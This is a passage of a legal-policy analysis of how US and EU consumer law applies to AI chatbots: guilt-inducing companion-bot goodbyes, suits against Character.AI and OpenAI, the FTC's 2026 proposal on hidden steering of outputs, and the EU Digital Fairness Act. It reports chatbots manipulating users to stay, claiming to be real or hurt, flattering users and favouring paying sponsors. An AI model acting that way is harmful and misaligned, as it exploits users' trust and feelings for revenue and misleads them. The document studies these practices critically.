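In another experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. It made people more curious but did not increase their enjoyment. An app evidently does not need a long relationship with someone to delay their departure, but nobody has yet tested the hint on people who have one.

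The harsher tactics caused a backlash. People who read replies in which the chatbot pretended to restrain the user or claimed to be hurt were more inclined to quit the app, warn others about it and think the company deserved to be sued. The hint caused no measurable backlash, even though people rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply. Luguri and Strahilevitz found a similar pattern with their mild and aggressive designs, but here the hint was also the most effective tactic.

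### A guilt trip with nothing false in it

Suppose someone tells a companion chatbot that they are going to bed, and it replies, "Already? You were going to tell me about your sister." The user had promised to do so earlier. The reply contains no false claim or sales pitch, but it may make the user feel guilty enough to stay another half hour.

Materiality is the easier part of the US deception test to meet, because the experiments show that replies like this affect what people do with a product. But the reply must also be likely to mislead, and a true message isn't deceptive just because it works. An enforcer could argue that the company left out its commercial reason for wanting the user to stay, but would have to show that the app had led users to think such pleas were for their benefit. Replika's slogan, "The AI companion who cares", offers some support for that argument, though many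 people would dismiss it as ordinary advertising.

Some of the other replies are easier to challenge as deceptive. "I need you" is false because the program needs nobody. Most adults would probably treat it as fiction, but a child might well believe it, which matters if the app targets children. The promise of "one more thing" is the most effective tactic and the least resented, but it would be one of the easiest to challenge if the chatbot had nothing in particular to add.

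Guilt would not ordinarily count as a substantial injury under the US unfairness test, but lost time might. When a chatbot claimed that leaving would hurt it, users stayed an extra 26 seconds on average, which is worth about 15 cents at the hourly value the FTC used for its fee rule. A million such replies would cost users about $150,000, but a case based on a few seconds of each user's time would be unusual. Users can also avoid the loss by closing the app, so an enforcer would have to argue that social pressure is a real obstacle to leaving. The case would be much stronger if heavy use damaged someone's health.

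The EU's ban on aggressive practices looks more promising because it does not require a falsehood. To exert undue influence, a company must hold a position of power over the user. It may well hold one over someone who confides in its app every night, but it has little power over someone who has chatted for 15 minutes. Timing is also a factor, and these replies arrive when the user is trying to leave. Still, one wistful sentence is unlikely to significantly limit anyone's ability to make an informed decision. Repeated pleas would come closer, as would a plea to someone who has told the app about a recent bereavement.

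An EU authority would also have to show that staying in the conversation is a transactional decision. A subscriber who chats for another ten minutes has arguably not decided to buy, pay for or keep anything. But staying in an app that shows advertisements or sells extras is similar to entering a shop, which the Court of Justice counts as a transactional decision. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertisements at the time of the audit. The European Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive goes further and treats continued use of a service, such as scrolling through a feed, as a transactional decision. That guidance does not bind courts, so the wording on continued use in the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act could matter a good deal.

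### Warmth is what people pay for

A company could reply that its users want a companion that seems sorry when they leave. Few people would fault a host for saying "So soon?" to a departing guest, and people in close relationships often persuade each other. Talking to a companion chatbot can also reduce loneliness, as De Freitas and other colleagues found in earlier research.

This is a good defence of warmth, but these tactics go beyond warmth. Jessie's neutral reply in the main experiment was also kind, and it let people leave. Flourish put no pressure on anyone in 200 goodbyes. People did not enjoy the conversation more when the chatbot held them back. You can also learn something about a friend from their disappointment, whereas a chatbot may produce the same words because they lengthen conversations and bring in revenue.

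But the experiments cannot settle the matter for committed users, because the participants had not chosen Jessie and the researchers paid them to take part. Someone who has spent months with a jealous character may like being asked to stay. A company could find out by asking users the next day whether they were glad they had stayed, or by making pleading an option that users have to switch on. If most users switched it on, the company would have a strong argument that the benefits outweigh any injury.

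### The attorneys general's letter

US states have done more than federal agencies to apply consumer law to companion chatbots. On 9 December 2025, a coalition of 42 state and territorial attorneys general wrote to 13 companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs" (State and Territorial Attorneys General, 2025; Pennsylvania Attorney General, *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*, 2025). The recipients included Character Technologies, Chai AI and Replika, as well as makers of general assistants such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

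The letter classes such outputs as dark patterns and includes "manipulating users to increase retention" among its examples. It cites chatbots that kept children talking longer by claiming to be real people who felt abandoned. It also blames training that relies too heavily on users' approval. The attorneys general warn that the companies may be breaking laws against unfair, deceptive or unconscionable practices, along with laws on defective products, warnings and children's privacy.

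They asked the companies to commit to 16 demands by 16 January 2026. One was to keep decisions about a model's safety separate from efforts to increase revenue. That addresses the cause of the problem, since a team rewarded for longer conversations has a conflict of interest when judging whether a chatbot discourages users from leaving. Another was to display a permanent warning about harmful outputs on the chat screen. This would probably achieve less, as similar banners did not reduce the influence of a sycophantic chatbot in the experiment described earlier.

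The letter also defines a delusional output very broadly, as one that is false, likely to mislead, or "anthropomorphic". Taken literally, that covers a companion chatbot writing "I missed you", and messages like this are much of what its users pay for. Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* points out that joint letters of this kind have no legal force.

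### Kentucky's case against Character.AI

A month later, Kentucky sued Character.AI's maker, Character Technologies, and the company's two founders. This was the first state lawsuit over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026).

The Commonwealth of Kentucky's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the company promoted its app as safe while knowing that characters exposed children to sexual content and encouraged self-harm. It describes two teenagers who died by suicide after long and often sexual or romantic conversations with characters on the app. Under the state's Consumer Protection Act, Kentucky makes three main arguments about the chatbot's behaviour:

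- **False assurances.** The company called the app safe and well moderated when it was neither.
- **Undisclosed risks.** It never told consumers that its characters would insist they were real, manipulate users psychologically and encourage them to isolate themselves.
- **Unfairness.** The app caused harm that people could not reasonably avoid, and the company's conduct was unconscionable and against public policy.

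The second argument can apply even when a guilt-inducing goodbye is true. Kentucky can argue that the company misled people about the product by not disclosing how its characters behave, without having to show that any particular message misled anyone. Materiality is then easy to establish, because most parents would want to know about psychological manipulation before letting a child use an app.

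But a company could weaken the deception claim without changing its characters by prominently disclosing that they may plead with users to stay. Kentucky would then have to rely on unfairness. The unfairness standard in its complaint is broader than the federal one, which does not allow a finding based primarily on public policy. The injuries it alleges are also far more serious than a few lost seconds.

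The company put disclaimers in its chats stating that characters are not real people, but Kentucky argues that the characters contradicted them. Courts may treat the disclaimers much as the Canadian Tribunal treated Cineplex's explanation of its fee, since a correction does little if the rest of the screen undermines it.

Kentucky is seeking an injunction, restitution and civil penalties of up to $2,000 for each wilful violation. Character Technologies says it has always prioritised safety. In November 2025, before Kentucky sued, it stopped offering open-ended chats to users it identified as under 18.

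### Rulings so far

No court appears to have ruled on Kentucky's claims yet, but rulings in a related case suggest how the arguments may fare. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of a private suit against Character Technologies go ahead, including a claim under Florida's law on deceptive and unfair practices. The suit concerns one of the two deaths that Kentucky describes. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that the judge dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. The consumer-law claim therefore got further than the one most directly about emotional harm, though the judge decided only that the case could continue.

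The other decision concerns TikTok, which Kentucky accuses of using features such as endless scrolling to keep children on the app. State AG Report's *TikTok Can't Scroll Past Kentucky's Lawsuit* describes how a state court let the case proceed under the same Consumer Protection Act. The court rejected TikTok's free-speech defence and its reliance on Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

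That partly helps Kentucky, because it shows that the Act can apply to designs that prolong use. But the court reasoned that the state's theory "does not depend upon the contents of any particular video or post", as quoted by Net Influencer. A case about guilt-inducing goodbyes would depend on a chatbot's exact words. Section 230 may protect a company less when its own model wrote those words, but the company's free-speech defence could be stronger.

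### Bankruptcy and new suits

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Two days later, 40 attorneys general told the court that any sale had to address the app's safety and privacy problems, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Their investigation had found potential violations of consumer-protection law. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the states had tried and failed to agree terms with the company before it filed. Kentucky's was still the only attorney general to have sued the company. Pennsylvania's medical board had also taken action in May over a character that allegedly posed as a licensed doctor.

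The states want any buyer to check users' ages properly, remove characters that pose as therapists or doctors, and stop misleading people about whether characters are human. The conditions that Bot Mutiny lists would still allow a character to make an adult feel guilty about leaving, as long as the character told the truth. The dispute turned to privacy in November, when 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale of users' data, as Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

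States have also extended this approach to a general-purpose assistant. In October 2026, at least eight sued OpenAI under their consumer-protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to harm themselves (AsiaOne, *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children*, 2026). Arizona accuses OpenAI of deceiving people about ChatGPT's safety (Arizona Attorney General, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*). Like Kentucky's suit, Arizona's relies on the company's public statements about its chatbot.

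## The Federal Trade Commission's 2026 proposal on steering AI outputs

Kentucky and Arizona accuse chatbot makers of misrepresenting how safe their products are. On 1 July 2026 the FTC (2026) asked for public comments on a similar theory about the aims behind an AI system's answers. A company may be deceiving its users if it presents its assistant as a source of the best available answers but secretly trains it to pursue something else. An enforcer may not need to find a false sentence in any answer, because the deception lies in how the company describes its product.

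The theory appears in the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which the Federal Register published on 7 July. A policy statement explains how an agency reads the law but creates no new duties. Earlier FTC cases about AI mostly concerned claims about what a product could do, such as DoNotPay's claim that its chatbot could replace a lawyer. Inside Privacy (2026) points out that the proposal focuses instead on the objectives that developers build into their systems.

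### From marketing to deception

The FTC argues in three steps:

1. AI companies tell consumers, directly or by implication, that their systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow.
2. Consumers therefore expect an assistant to pursue the aims they give it, or aims they would ordinarily assume.
3. A company that steers outputs toward other aims without saying so is likely to mislead them about something material.

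For the first step, the FTC quotes marketing in which xAI calls its assistant Grok a "truth-seeking AI companion" and Anthropic describes Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure". Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, a submission from a technology-policy think tank, dismiss such claims as puffery, or sales talk too vague to test.

*Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (Sayyed, 2026) is more sympathetic. Sayyed, who once ran the FTC's policy planning office, agrees that undisclosed and material steering can deceive people. But Sayyed argues that the FTC would have to show what each company's words led consumers to believe, using surveys or similar evidence where the meaning isn't plain. It can't infer one promise for a whole industry from a few slogans.

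ICLE, a research centre that applies economics to law, adds that companies warn users about mistakes. OpenAI, for instance, says that accuracy "will never reach 100%". These warnings are a weak defence against a charge of steering, because a user who knows that an assistant may get a hotel's price wrong may still not know that it favours hotels that pay commission.

The evidence for the second step is thin. The FTC says that people accept AI outputs without further checking more than 90% of the time, a figure it takes from a Forbes column about Anthropic's research. Szóka and colleagues reply that users may just be busy or lazy. Sayyed thinks the figure may show that people rely on the answers, but it doesn't show what they expect a developer to train for. The FTC accepts that AI systems often pursue several objectives and that consumers often expect this. ACT, a trade group for app developers,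 notes that the "best output" from a creative-writing tool differs from the best output for a child.

A survey could fill much of this gap by asking users of a particular assistant what they think determines its recommendations.

Materiality looks easier to prove. In an experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, disclosing a chatbot's aim and instructions roughly halved its influence, which suggests that people can care about an assistant's aims. Sayyed objects, however, that the proposal presumes materiality, even though the FTC's 1983 statement calls for special caution with implied claims that don't concern a product's central characteristics.

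### Errors, refusals and disclosures

The FTC is concerned with deliberate design choices. It does not treat a hallucination, a false answer that results from a model's technical limits, as deceptive in itself.

The proposal also exempts refusals to produce legally unprotected content and limits that a developer imposes for cybersecurity. Sayyed considers this inconsistent, because an undisclosed safety rule can frustrate a user's request just as an undisclosed political aim can. One possible distinction is that users can usually see a refusal and look elsewhere, but can't easily tell a slanted answer from any other. This would justify exempting open refusals, but not an assistant that quietly gives a worse answer for safety reasons.

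A company can design its AI system to serve an aim users don't expect if it discloses that aim. The FTC wants the disclosure to be clear and conspicuous, and to dispel the idea that the company designed the system to give the best possible answer. A line in the terms of service isn't enough, and a notice that appears once and is then found only in the fine print probably isn't either, as PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) explains. The further the system departs from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure has to be. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* finds little guidance on what disclosure would be adequate in practice.

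This standard is stricter than a "Sponsored" label, but it still concerns what users expect rather than what they choose. In the book experiment, the chatbot kept most of its influence despite a warning and labels. A company could therefore meet the FTC's standard and still steer many of its users.

### The executive order and Colorado's law

The proposal responds to Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025. The order told the FTC to explain how the ban on deception applies to AI models, and when it overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs". Both FTC commissioners voted to publish the draft. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) calls it "curious" that the agency invited comments, since a policy statement doesn't require them.

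The order singled out Colorado, which had passed a law against "algorithmic discrimination". In April 2026 xAI challenged that law in court, the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, and a federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement. Colorado then replaced the law with one that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The FTC says the new version still "poses many of the same concerns".

Suppose a landlord uses an AI tool to predict which applicants will pay their rent. The developer adjusts the scores to avoid liability for rejecting too many people from one group, but doesn't tell the landlord. In the FTC's view, the landlord expected the most accurate prediction and didn't get it.

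Critics dispute both the law and the example's premise. *The Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a joint comment by the advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, explains that Colorado's new law covers systems that influence important decisions on matters such as jobs, housing and loans. It therefore doesn't cover an ordinary hotel-recommendation chatbot. The law requires developers to document their systems and businesses to notify the people affected, and it divides responsibility for discrimination that state law already prohibits.

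In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, NCLC, which represents low-income consumers, rejects the assumption that reducing bias makes a system less accurate. A tool trained on a landlord's past decisions may underrate reliable tenants from a group the landlord rarely accepted, and correcting this bias would improve its predictions.

The FTC also argues that federal law preempts a state law that forces companies to deceive consumers. Its own approach to disclosure undermines this argument. As Sayyed points out, a developer can comply with both laws by adjusting its system to satisfy Colorado and telling customers that it has done so. ICLE favours a national framework for AI, but knows of no relevant state law that makes it impossible to obey the FTC Act as well.

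A policy statement also cannot override state law by itself. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF compare the FTC's proposal to principles for internet providers that the Federal Communications Commission issued as a policy statement in 2005. When the FCC tried to enforce those principles against Comcast, a federal appeals court threw out its order because such statements do not give an agency powers that Congress has withheld. The proposal's remaining point, that obeying a state law doesn't excuse deception, is modest, and neither Sayyed nor the three groups dispute it.

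### Steering for sponsors, time and sales

The FTC's examples are mainly ideological. They include a model whose developer trains it to correct "historical injustices" in the facts, a company that puts "equity" ahead of accuracy, and employees who use a model to promote their politics. But the reasoning also applies to financial motives, because the FTC says that a company's motive for deceiving people is irrelevant and gives profit as an example.

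Suppose a developer earns commission from some hotels and trains its general-purpose assistant to favour them. A user asks for the best quiet hotel under $200, and the assistant recommends one that pays commission, although a quieter one was available for less. If the developer has presented the assistant as an impartial adviser, the user reasonably expects the recommendation to follow the request, and most people would want to know about the commission.

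Even Szóka and colleagues, who think most of the proposal is unconstitutional, accept that product advice based on a hidden financial interest may be deceptive. They note that the FTC has long said the same about search engines that don't mark paid results. Hidden financial interests are thus the least disputed application of the theory, but the FTC's examples largely omit them, just as assistants have begun to carry advertisements.

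The answer changes if the assistant belongs to the hotel, because few people expect a hotel chain's own chatbot to recommend a rival. Training it to sell the chain's rooms doesn't by itself contradict what they expect. The law still forbids the chain to mislead them about the price or the rooms, but the steering theory adds little to the ordinary deception test.

Training an assistant to keep people talking is a harder case. Under the FTC's theory, as under Kentucky's argument about undisclosed risks, an enforcer could challenge the company's description of the product instead of any particular guilt-inducing goodbye. The contradiction is clear if a company advertises that its assistant saves people time but trains it to lengthen conversations, and less clear if the company's slogan is as vague as Replika's.

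### A bias that nobody chose

Training can also produce a slant that no employee asked for. For example, a ticket seller's assistant trained to increase sales could learn to mention fees last. The exemption for technical errors should not cover this, because the assistant did what its training rewarded and the developer chose the reward. Whether users had reason to expect the assistant to try to increase sales is a separate question that depends on whose assistant it is.

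The flattery that followed OpenAI's GPT-4o update fits the exemption better. OpenAI added users' ratings to the model's rewards but didn't intend the model to flatter them. Approval is also much closer than sales to what users want. The flattery therefore looks like an error at first. If a company discovers such a tendency and keeps offering the assistant without fixing or disclosing it, the failure to disclose becomes deliberate.

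The exemption also reflects the FTC's priorities more than the limits of the law, since the deception test doesn't require intent. If a company advertises "impartial recommendations", testers could disprove the claim by finding that its assistant consistently favors the most expensive option, even if the company never planned it.

Sayyed wants the FTC to widen the exemption to cover the ordinary balancing of several objectives. That makes sense for accuracy, safety and tone. But unless the wider exemption depended on disclosure, a seller could describe sales as one of those objectives.

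### No unaltered model

If steering means moving an assistant away from its natural answers, an enforcer needs to know what those answers would have been. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that an assistant has no natural answers. A language model first learns statistical patterns from a huge body of text. At that stage it is poor at many useful tasks and may ramble instead of answering a question. Developers make it useful through post-training, which teaches it how to converse and which kinds of replies people prefer. Post-training requires them to make choices, so there is no earlier, purely truthful version to return to.

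The three groups also doubt that a whole assistant can be "accurate". Individual facts can be right or wrong, but an assistant, like a search engine, has to guess what the user wants and pick from nearly unlimited possible answers. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) makes much the same criticism of how the FTC thinks developers build these systems.

An assistant that has no effect on people would not be neutral either. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), from the Berkeley research centre CHAI, describes a hypothetical model trained to leave people's voting intentions unchanged. The training would treat good and bad reasons for changing one's mind alike, so the model might argue with people who were about to change their minds, hide important facts or even lie. Similarly, an assistant trained to have no influence on hotel bookings could learn not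 to mention that a hotel is next door to a nightclub.

This objection rules out any general test of whether a model is unbiased, but it is weaker against a claim about one particular influence. If an investigator switches the sponsor and each hotel gets a warmer description when it pays, the payment caused the difference, whatever the ideal description would have been. An investigator can't switch political values in the same way, because the model acquired them throughout training.

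An enforcer could compare an assistant's training with the developer's documents as well as its advertising. Lawfare discusses published "constitutions", such as Anthropic's Constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, which describe how a company intends its models to behave. But a court might ask how many consumers had seen such a document.

Sayyed would limit the theory to things anyone can verify, such as whether an assistant obeyed a stated limit or consulted the sources it named. The FTC would not judge how persuasive advice was. Such a rule would cover an assistant that ignores a request for the cheapest hotel, but not one that describes the cheaper of two suitable hotels a little unenthusiastically. The FTC could address that second case with proof that money changed the description, without having to decide which description was right.

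### Free speech

The First Amendment is a more serious obstacle when the FTC objects to an assistant's opinions. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that social media platforms express themselves when they select and arrange other people's posts, and that government may not "un-bias" the result. ICLE argues that AI companies use the same kind of editorial judgement, and that users also have a right to receive the answers. The Court has not settled the question for AI, and one justice in *Moody* expressly left it open.

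Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF apply the FTC's reasoning to newspapers. An agency that followed it would find that newspapers promise the truth and that readers rely on this promise, then order any paper with an undisclosed ideology to change its editing or carry a prominent disclaimer. Few people would call that consumer protection. A future FTC could also use this power to police AI outputs about climate science or vaccines.

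The three groups suspect that enforcement would be partisan. They cite episodes in which Grok praised Elon Musk extravagantly or brought up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations, and say that the FTC took no action against xAI, while the administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The comparison involves different agencies and disputes, so it doesn't prove that the FTC would be unfair, but it shows why a test based on "ideology" leads people to suspect partisanship.

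Commercial speech gets less protection than other speech, as in the *Spirit Airlines* ruling on fares. Szóka and colleagues use two episodes to show which claims the FTC can challenge. In 2004 the FTC's chairman declined to investigate Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced", because the agency would have had to judge the news coverage itself. In a 2020 case about a book on diabetes, a federal court refused to weigh the book's medical theories, but found two claims in its advertising that the FTC could challenge. One was that the programme had "nothing to do with changing your diet", although part of the programme was about diet.

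The claim "hotels cannot pay to influence our recommendations" is like the claim about diet, because a court can check it against contracts and training records without deciding which hotel is best. The claim "our assistant gives balanced answers about history" is like the Fox slogan.

Szóka and colleagues also dispute the FTC's view that motive is irrelevant, arguing that an economic motive is part of what makes speech commercial. Sayyed accepts the FTC's view. They are addressing different questions. A company's motive doesn't affect whether it misled someone, but it may affect whether the government can regulate the speech. Steering for a sponsor's money is easier both to treat as deceptive and to regulate as commercial speech.

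The same distinction matters for disclosures. Courts generally let the government require companies to state "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they sell. "We earn a commission if you book this hotel" fits that description. Requiring a company to state that it puts ideology before accuracy would force it to take the government's side in an argument about the company's own values.

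Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF prefer factual disclosures, such as the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives an assistant). The prompt already exists, so the developer would not have to state a belief. In a 2026 study they cite, 89% of participants supported disclosing system prompts to some degree. A system prompt wouldn't reveal a preference learned from sales data, but an equally factual statement of what the developer rewarded in training would.

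### After the comment period

Comments closed on 31 July, and the Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal at the end of August 2026. A final version would have little case law behind it. TechFreedom's *Letter re Deceptive AI Policy Statement Public Comments* (2026) found that none of the FTC's consumer-protection cases about AI appeared to have produced a decision on the merits, whereas the 1983 deception statement summarised decades of such decisions.

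Sayyed suggests that the FTC first use its power to demand information from companies to learn what they promise, what consumers expect and whether hidden steering happens. The FTC used this power on chatbots in September 2025, when it ordered seven companies to report on their safety practices, use of data and ways of making money as part of an inquiry focused on children.

The FTC has since opened an investigation into possible violations. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

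A demand for documents or testimony is not an accusation, and the reported subjects do not include steering. But an agency that can compel a company to hand over its safety records could also ask what the company rewarded in training and what its tests showed. Amazon's internal surveys and memos were important evidence in the Prime case, and a steering case would need similar evidence.

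## The European Union's proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. Unlike the FTC's proposal, which interprets an existing law, this regulation would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 and add rules on dark patterns, subscriptions, addictive features and AI agents that buy things for people. In *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), a collection of experts' reactions, law professor Christoph Busch of the University of Osnabrück calls it the biggest reform of consumer law in 20 years.

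According to its opening memorandum, the European Commission's draft *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) keeps the substance of the directive, including its tests for misleading and aggressive practices and its blacklist. An assistant whose overall presentation misleads people would therefore break the new law as well as the directive.

The change of legal form matters mainly for enforcement. A directive works through national laws, so the EU now has 27 versions of these rules, while a regulation applies directly. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) considers this the more important reason for the switch, because the Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly. The Commission could then investigate the most widespread infringements itself and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. When national authorities work together on a cross-border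 case, the maximum fine would have to be at least 4% of the company's turnover in the countries concerned. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, including €1 billion in those countries, the Commission's maximum would be €600 million, while the national maximum could be as low as €40 million.

### Continued use and personal circumstances

Under Article 3(3) of the draft, continuing to use a service is a transactional decision (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, 2026). The Act would make the Commission's 2021 guidance on this point binding.

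This would remove one obstacle to a case against a companion chatbot that pleads with users to stay when they say goodbye, because an authority would no longer have to compare staying in the app to entering a shop. The authority would still have to show that the plea was misleading or aggressive.

The draft requires companies to let people switch off addictive features such as autoplay and endless scrolling. Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues that the proposal leaves too much of the work to users (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*). The objection is especially strong for chatbots, because users may not notice a chatbot's habit of hinting at "one more thing", and unlike autoplay, it has no obvious setting to turn it off.

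The Commission estimates in its impact assessment that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, or about €30 per person in the EU. That figure includes the value of lost time, so the Commission at least treats time as something a company can take from people unfairly.

The draft also widens the idea of a vulnerable consumer. The 2005 directive lists age, infirmity and credulity, and Article 5(3) of the draft adds misfortunes and other circumstances "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and her co-authors welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from a person's situation, not just from belonging to a category.

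This could matter more for assistants than for websites. A hotel's web page cannot detect that a visitor has just lost a parent, but an assistant may have spent the previous hour helping that person plan the funeral. However, the wording, which comes from the existing rules on aggressive practices, sets a high threshold that ordinary loneliness probably would not meet.

A related rule on advertising is narrower than the Commission once intended. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the impact assessment's preferred option included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities. Article 12 instead bans profile-based advertising only when the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the person is a minor, or when the advertising uses especially sensitive data, such as data on health or religion. An assistant would probably break this rule if it used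 a user's depression to select an advertisement, but if it used the fact that the user had recently been made redundant, an authority would have to rely on the general tests.

### The ban on manipulative interfaces

Article 10 would ban any online interface that a trader designs, organises or operates in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or in a way that is otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. It would apply to every trader with an online interface. The Digital Services Act already has a similar ban, but that ban covers only online platforms and excludes practices that the 2005 directive covers.

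A new part of the blacklist would name designs that are unfair in all circumstances. In *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, Dolejš reports that the whole list has 62 items, ten of them dark patterns. The dark patterns include creating an impression of scarcity, presenting refusal as the wrong choice, and making the highlighted option look like the only one. Amazon's link "No thanks, I do not want FREE delivery" comes close to presenting refusal as the wrong choice.

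The Commission could add further designs without a new law, so it could respond faster when companies, or the assistants they train, find new tricks. Sibony and her co-authors want this power to cover the entire blacklist, not just the digital part. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts a dispute over whether the EU's treaties let the Commission extend outright bans this way, since only the legislature may change the essential elements of a law.

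Any breach of the new digital rules would automatically count as unfair. To establish a breach of Article 10, an authority would still have to show that the interface was likely to deceive or manipulate people. That might be easier than proving the effect of a cognitive bias under the Court of Justice's Compass Banca ruling. But a court could read the word "otherwise" to mean that manipulation counts only if it distorts economic behaviour, and authorities would then face much of the same burden of proof.

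The rules on prices are more concrete. The draft keeps the duty to give the full price in an invitation to purchase. BEUC, the European consumers' organisation, had asked in its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) for a plain ban, like Britain's, on adding mandatory fees during a purchase.

Article 14 deals with games that set prices in their own currency. If 1,000 gems cost €9.99, a sword for 800 gems costs about €8, and the game would have to show that amount. In effect, the law would require the reference presentation. If a trader knows with reasonable certainty that a buyer is a minor or vulnerable, Article 13 would ban personalised prices that are reasonably likely to cause harm.

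The draft would also allow a free trial to become a paid subscription only if the customer expressly agreed when the trial ended. Under that rule, Amazon could not have charged people who clicked "Get FREE Same-Day Delivery" without realising they were joining Prime, unless they confirmed later. Busch likes this rule but points out that it applies only to free trials, so a company could avoid it by charging one euro for the trial.

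### Whether a chatbot's wording is interface design

Article 10 concerns interfaces, but an assistant persuades people mainly through words, so a court would have to decide whether the wording of a reply is part of an interface's design.

There are good arguments that the rules on online interfaces cover what an assistant says in a chat. The Digital Services Act defines an online interface as any software, including websites and apps, and a chatbot is software. Article 10 also covers how a trader operates an interface, which is broader than its layout. Some of the blacklisted designs consist of words, such as a link that makes refusal sound foolish, which can have the same size and colour as any other link. If a company may not put that wording on a link, it would be odd to let its assistant write the same thing in a chat.

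On the other hand, much of what software displays is not design. A newspaper's website is an online interface, but a misleading news story on it is not a fault in the interface. An assistant's reply resembles the story in some ways, because it is new text written to answer a question and no designer approved it. A company could also argue that the draft covers automated systems in separate articles.

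A court could reasonably treat an assistant's general tendency as design even if it would not treat a single sentence that way. The company writes the assistant's instructions and decides what to reward in training, just as it decides where to put a button. To show such a tendency, an authority would need evidence from many conversations, such as a test that compares the assistant's answers when the sponsor changes. Lawmakers could avoid the argument by mentioning generated text in Article 10.

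If a court excluded chatbot wording from a rule against manipulation, the general tests would still apply to it. The main difference is that those tests don't use the word "manipulate", which could cover influence that involves neither a false impression nor pressure. For example, "manipulate" might be a better description than "deceive" for an assistant that describes a sponsored hotel warmly and at length but gives each rival one flat sentence.

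Scholars have not yet settled how the draft treats assistants. Sibony and her co-authors find that parts of the text need clarification, and leave AI agents and the draft's technological neutrality for later analysis. They also criticise the title, because the regulation would cover shops as well as websites. The regulation's scope matters for voice assistants, which have no screen but can still mention the sponsored hotel first and describe the others less enthusiastically.

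Other EU rules leave similar gaps. Busch (2026) explains in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* that the Digital Services Act's rules on recommendations may apply to an AI agent only if the agent counts as an online platform. The 2005 directive's technology-neutral rules on rankings are a safer basis.

### Agents that buy for their users

Articles 26 and 27 concern "automated systems", meaning software that can act and make decisions with legal effects for its user, such as concluding a contract, without human intervention. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), written by lawyers at the Irish firm William Fry, explains that the definition covers a shop's own purchasing assistant, an independent agent that buys from many shops, and simpler software that reorders household supplies. The definition does not depend on the AI Act's definition of AI. Software that can buy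 by itself is covered even if its user approves every purchase.

On first use, the consumer must choose how much freedom to give the system:

- The consumer confirms every contract.
- The consumer confirms only some contracts, according to criteria such as a maximum price.
- The system concludes contracts without asking.

Consumers can change this setting at any time. When the system asks for confirmation, it must first give the main facts about the contract, including the price and the seller's identity.

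Article 26(4)(b) overrides the setting if the provider receives payment for proposing a contract or has a conflict of interest involving the seller. The system must then disclose this and ask the consumer to confirm. The table shows how the three settings would work if someone asked an agent for a quiet hotel room and set €150 as the price above which it must ask.

| Setting | Room at €140, no commission | Room at €140, with commission | Room at €170, no commission |
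|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm everything | Asks | Discloses and asks | Asks |
| Confirm above €150 | Books | Discloses and asks | Asks |
| Confirm nothing | Books | Discloses and asks | Books |

The William Fry lawyers describe this as a duty of loyalty, which requires an agent to put its client first. They also note that an agent funded by subscriptions can work by itself, whereas one funded by commissions has to keep interrupting its user. A company that wants its agent to be convenient would therefore have a reason to give up commissions, which may do more good than the disclosure itself.

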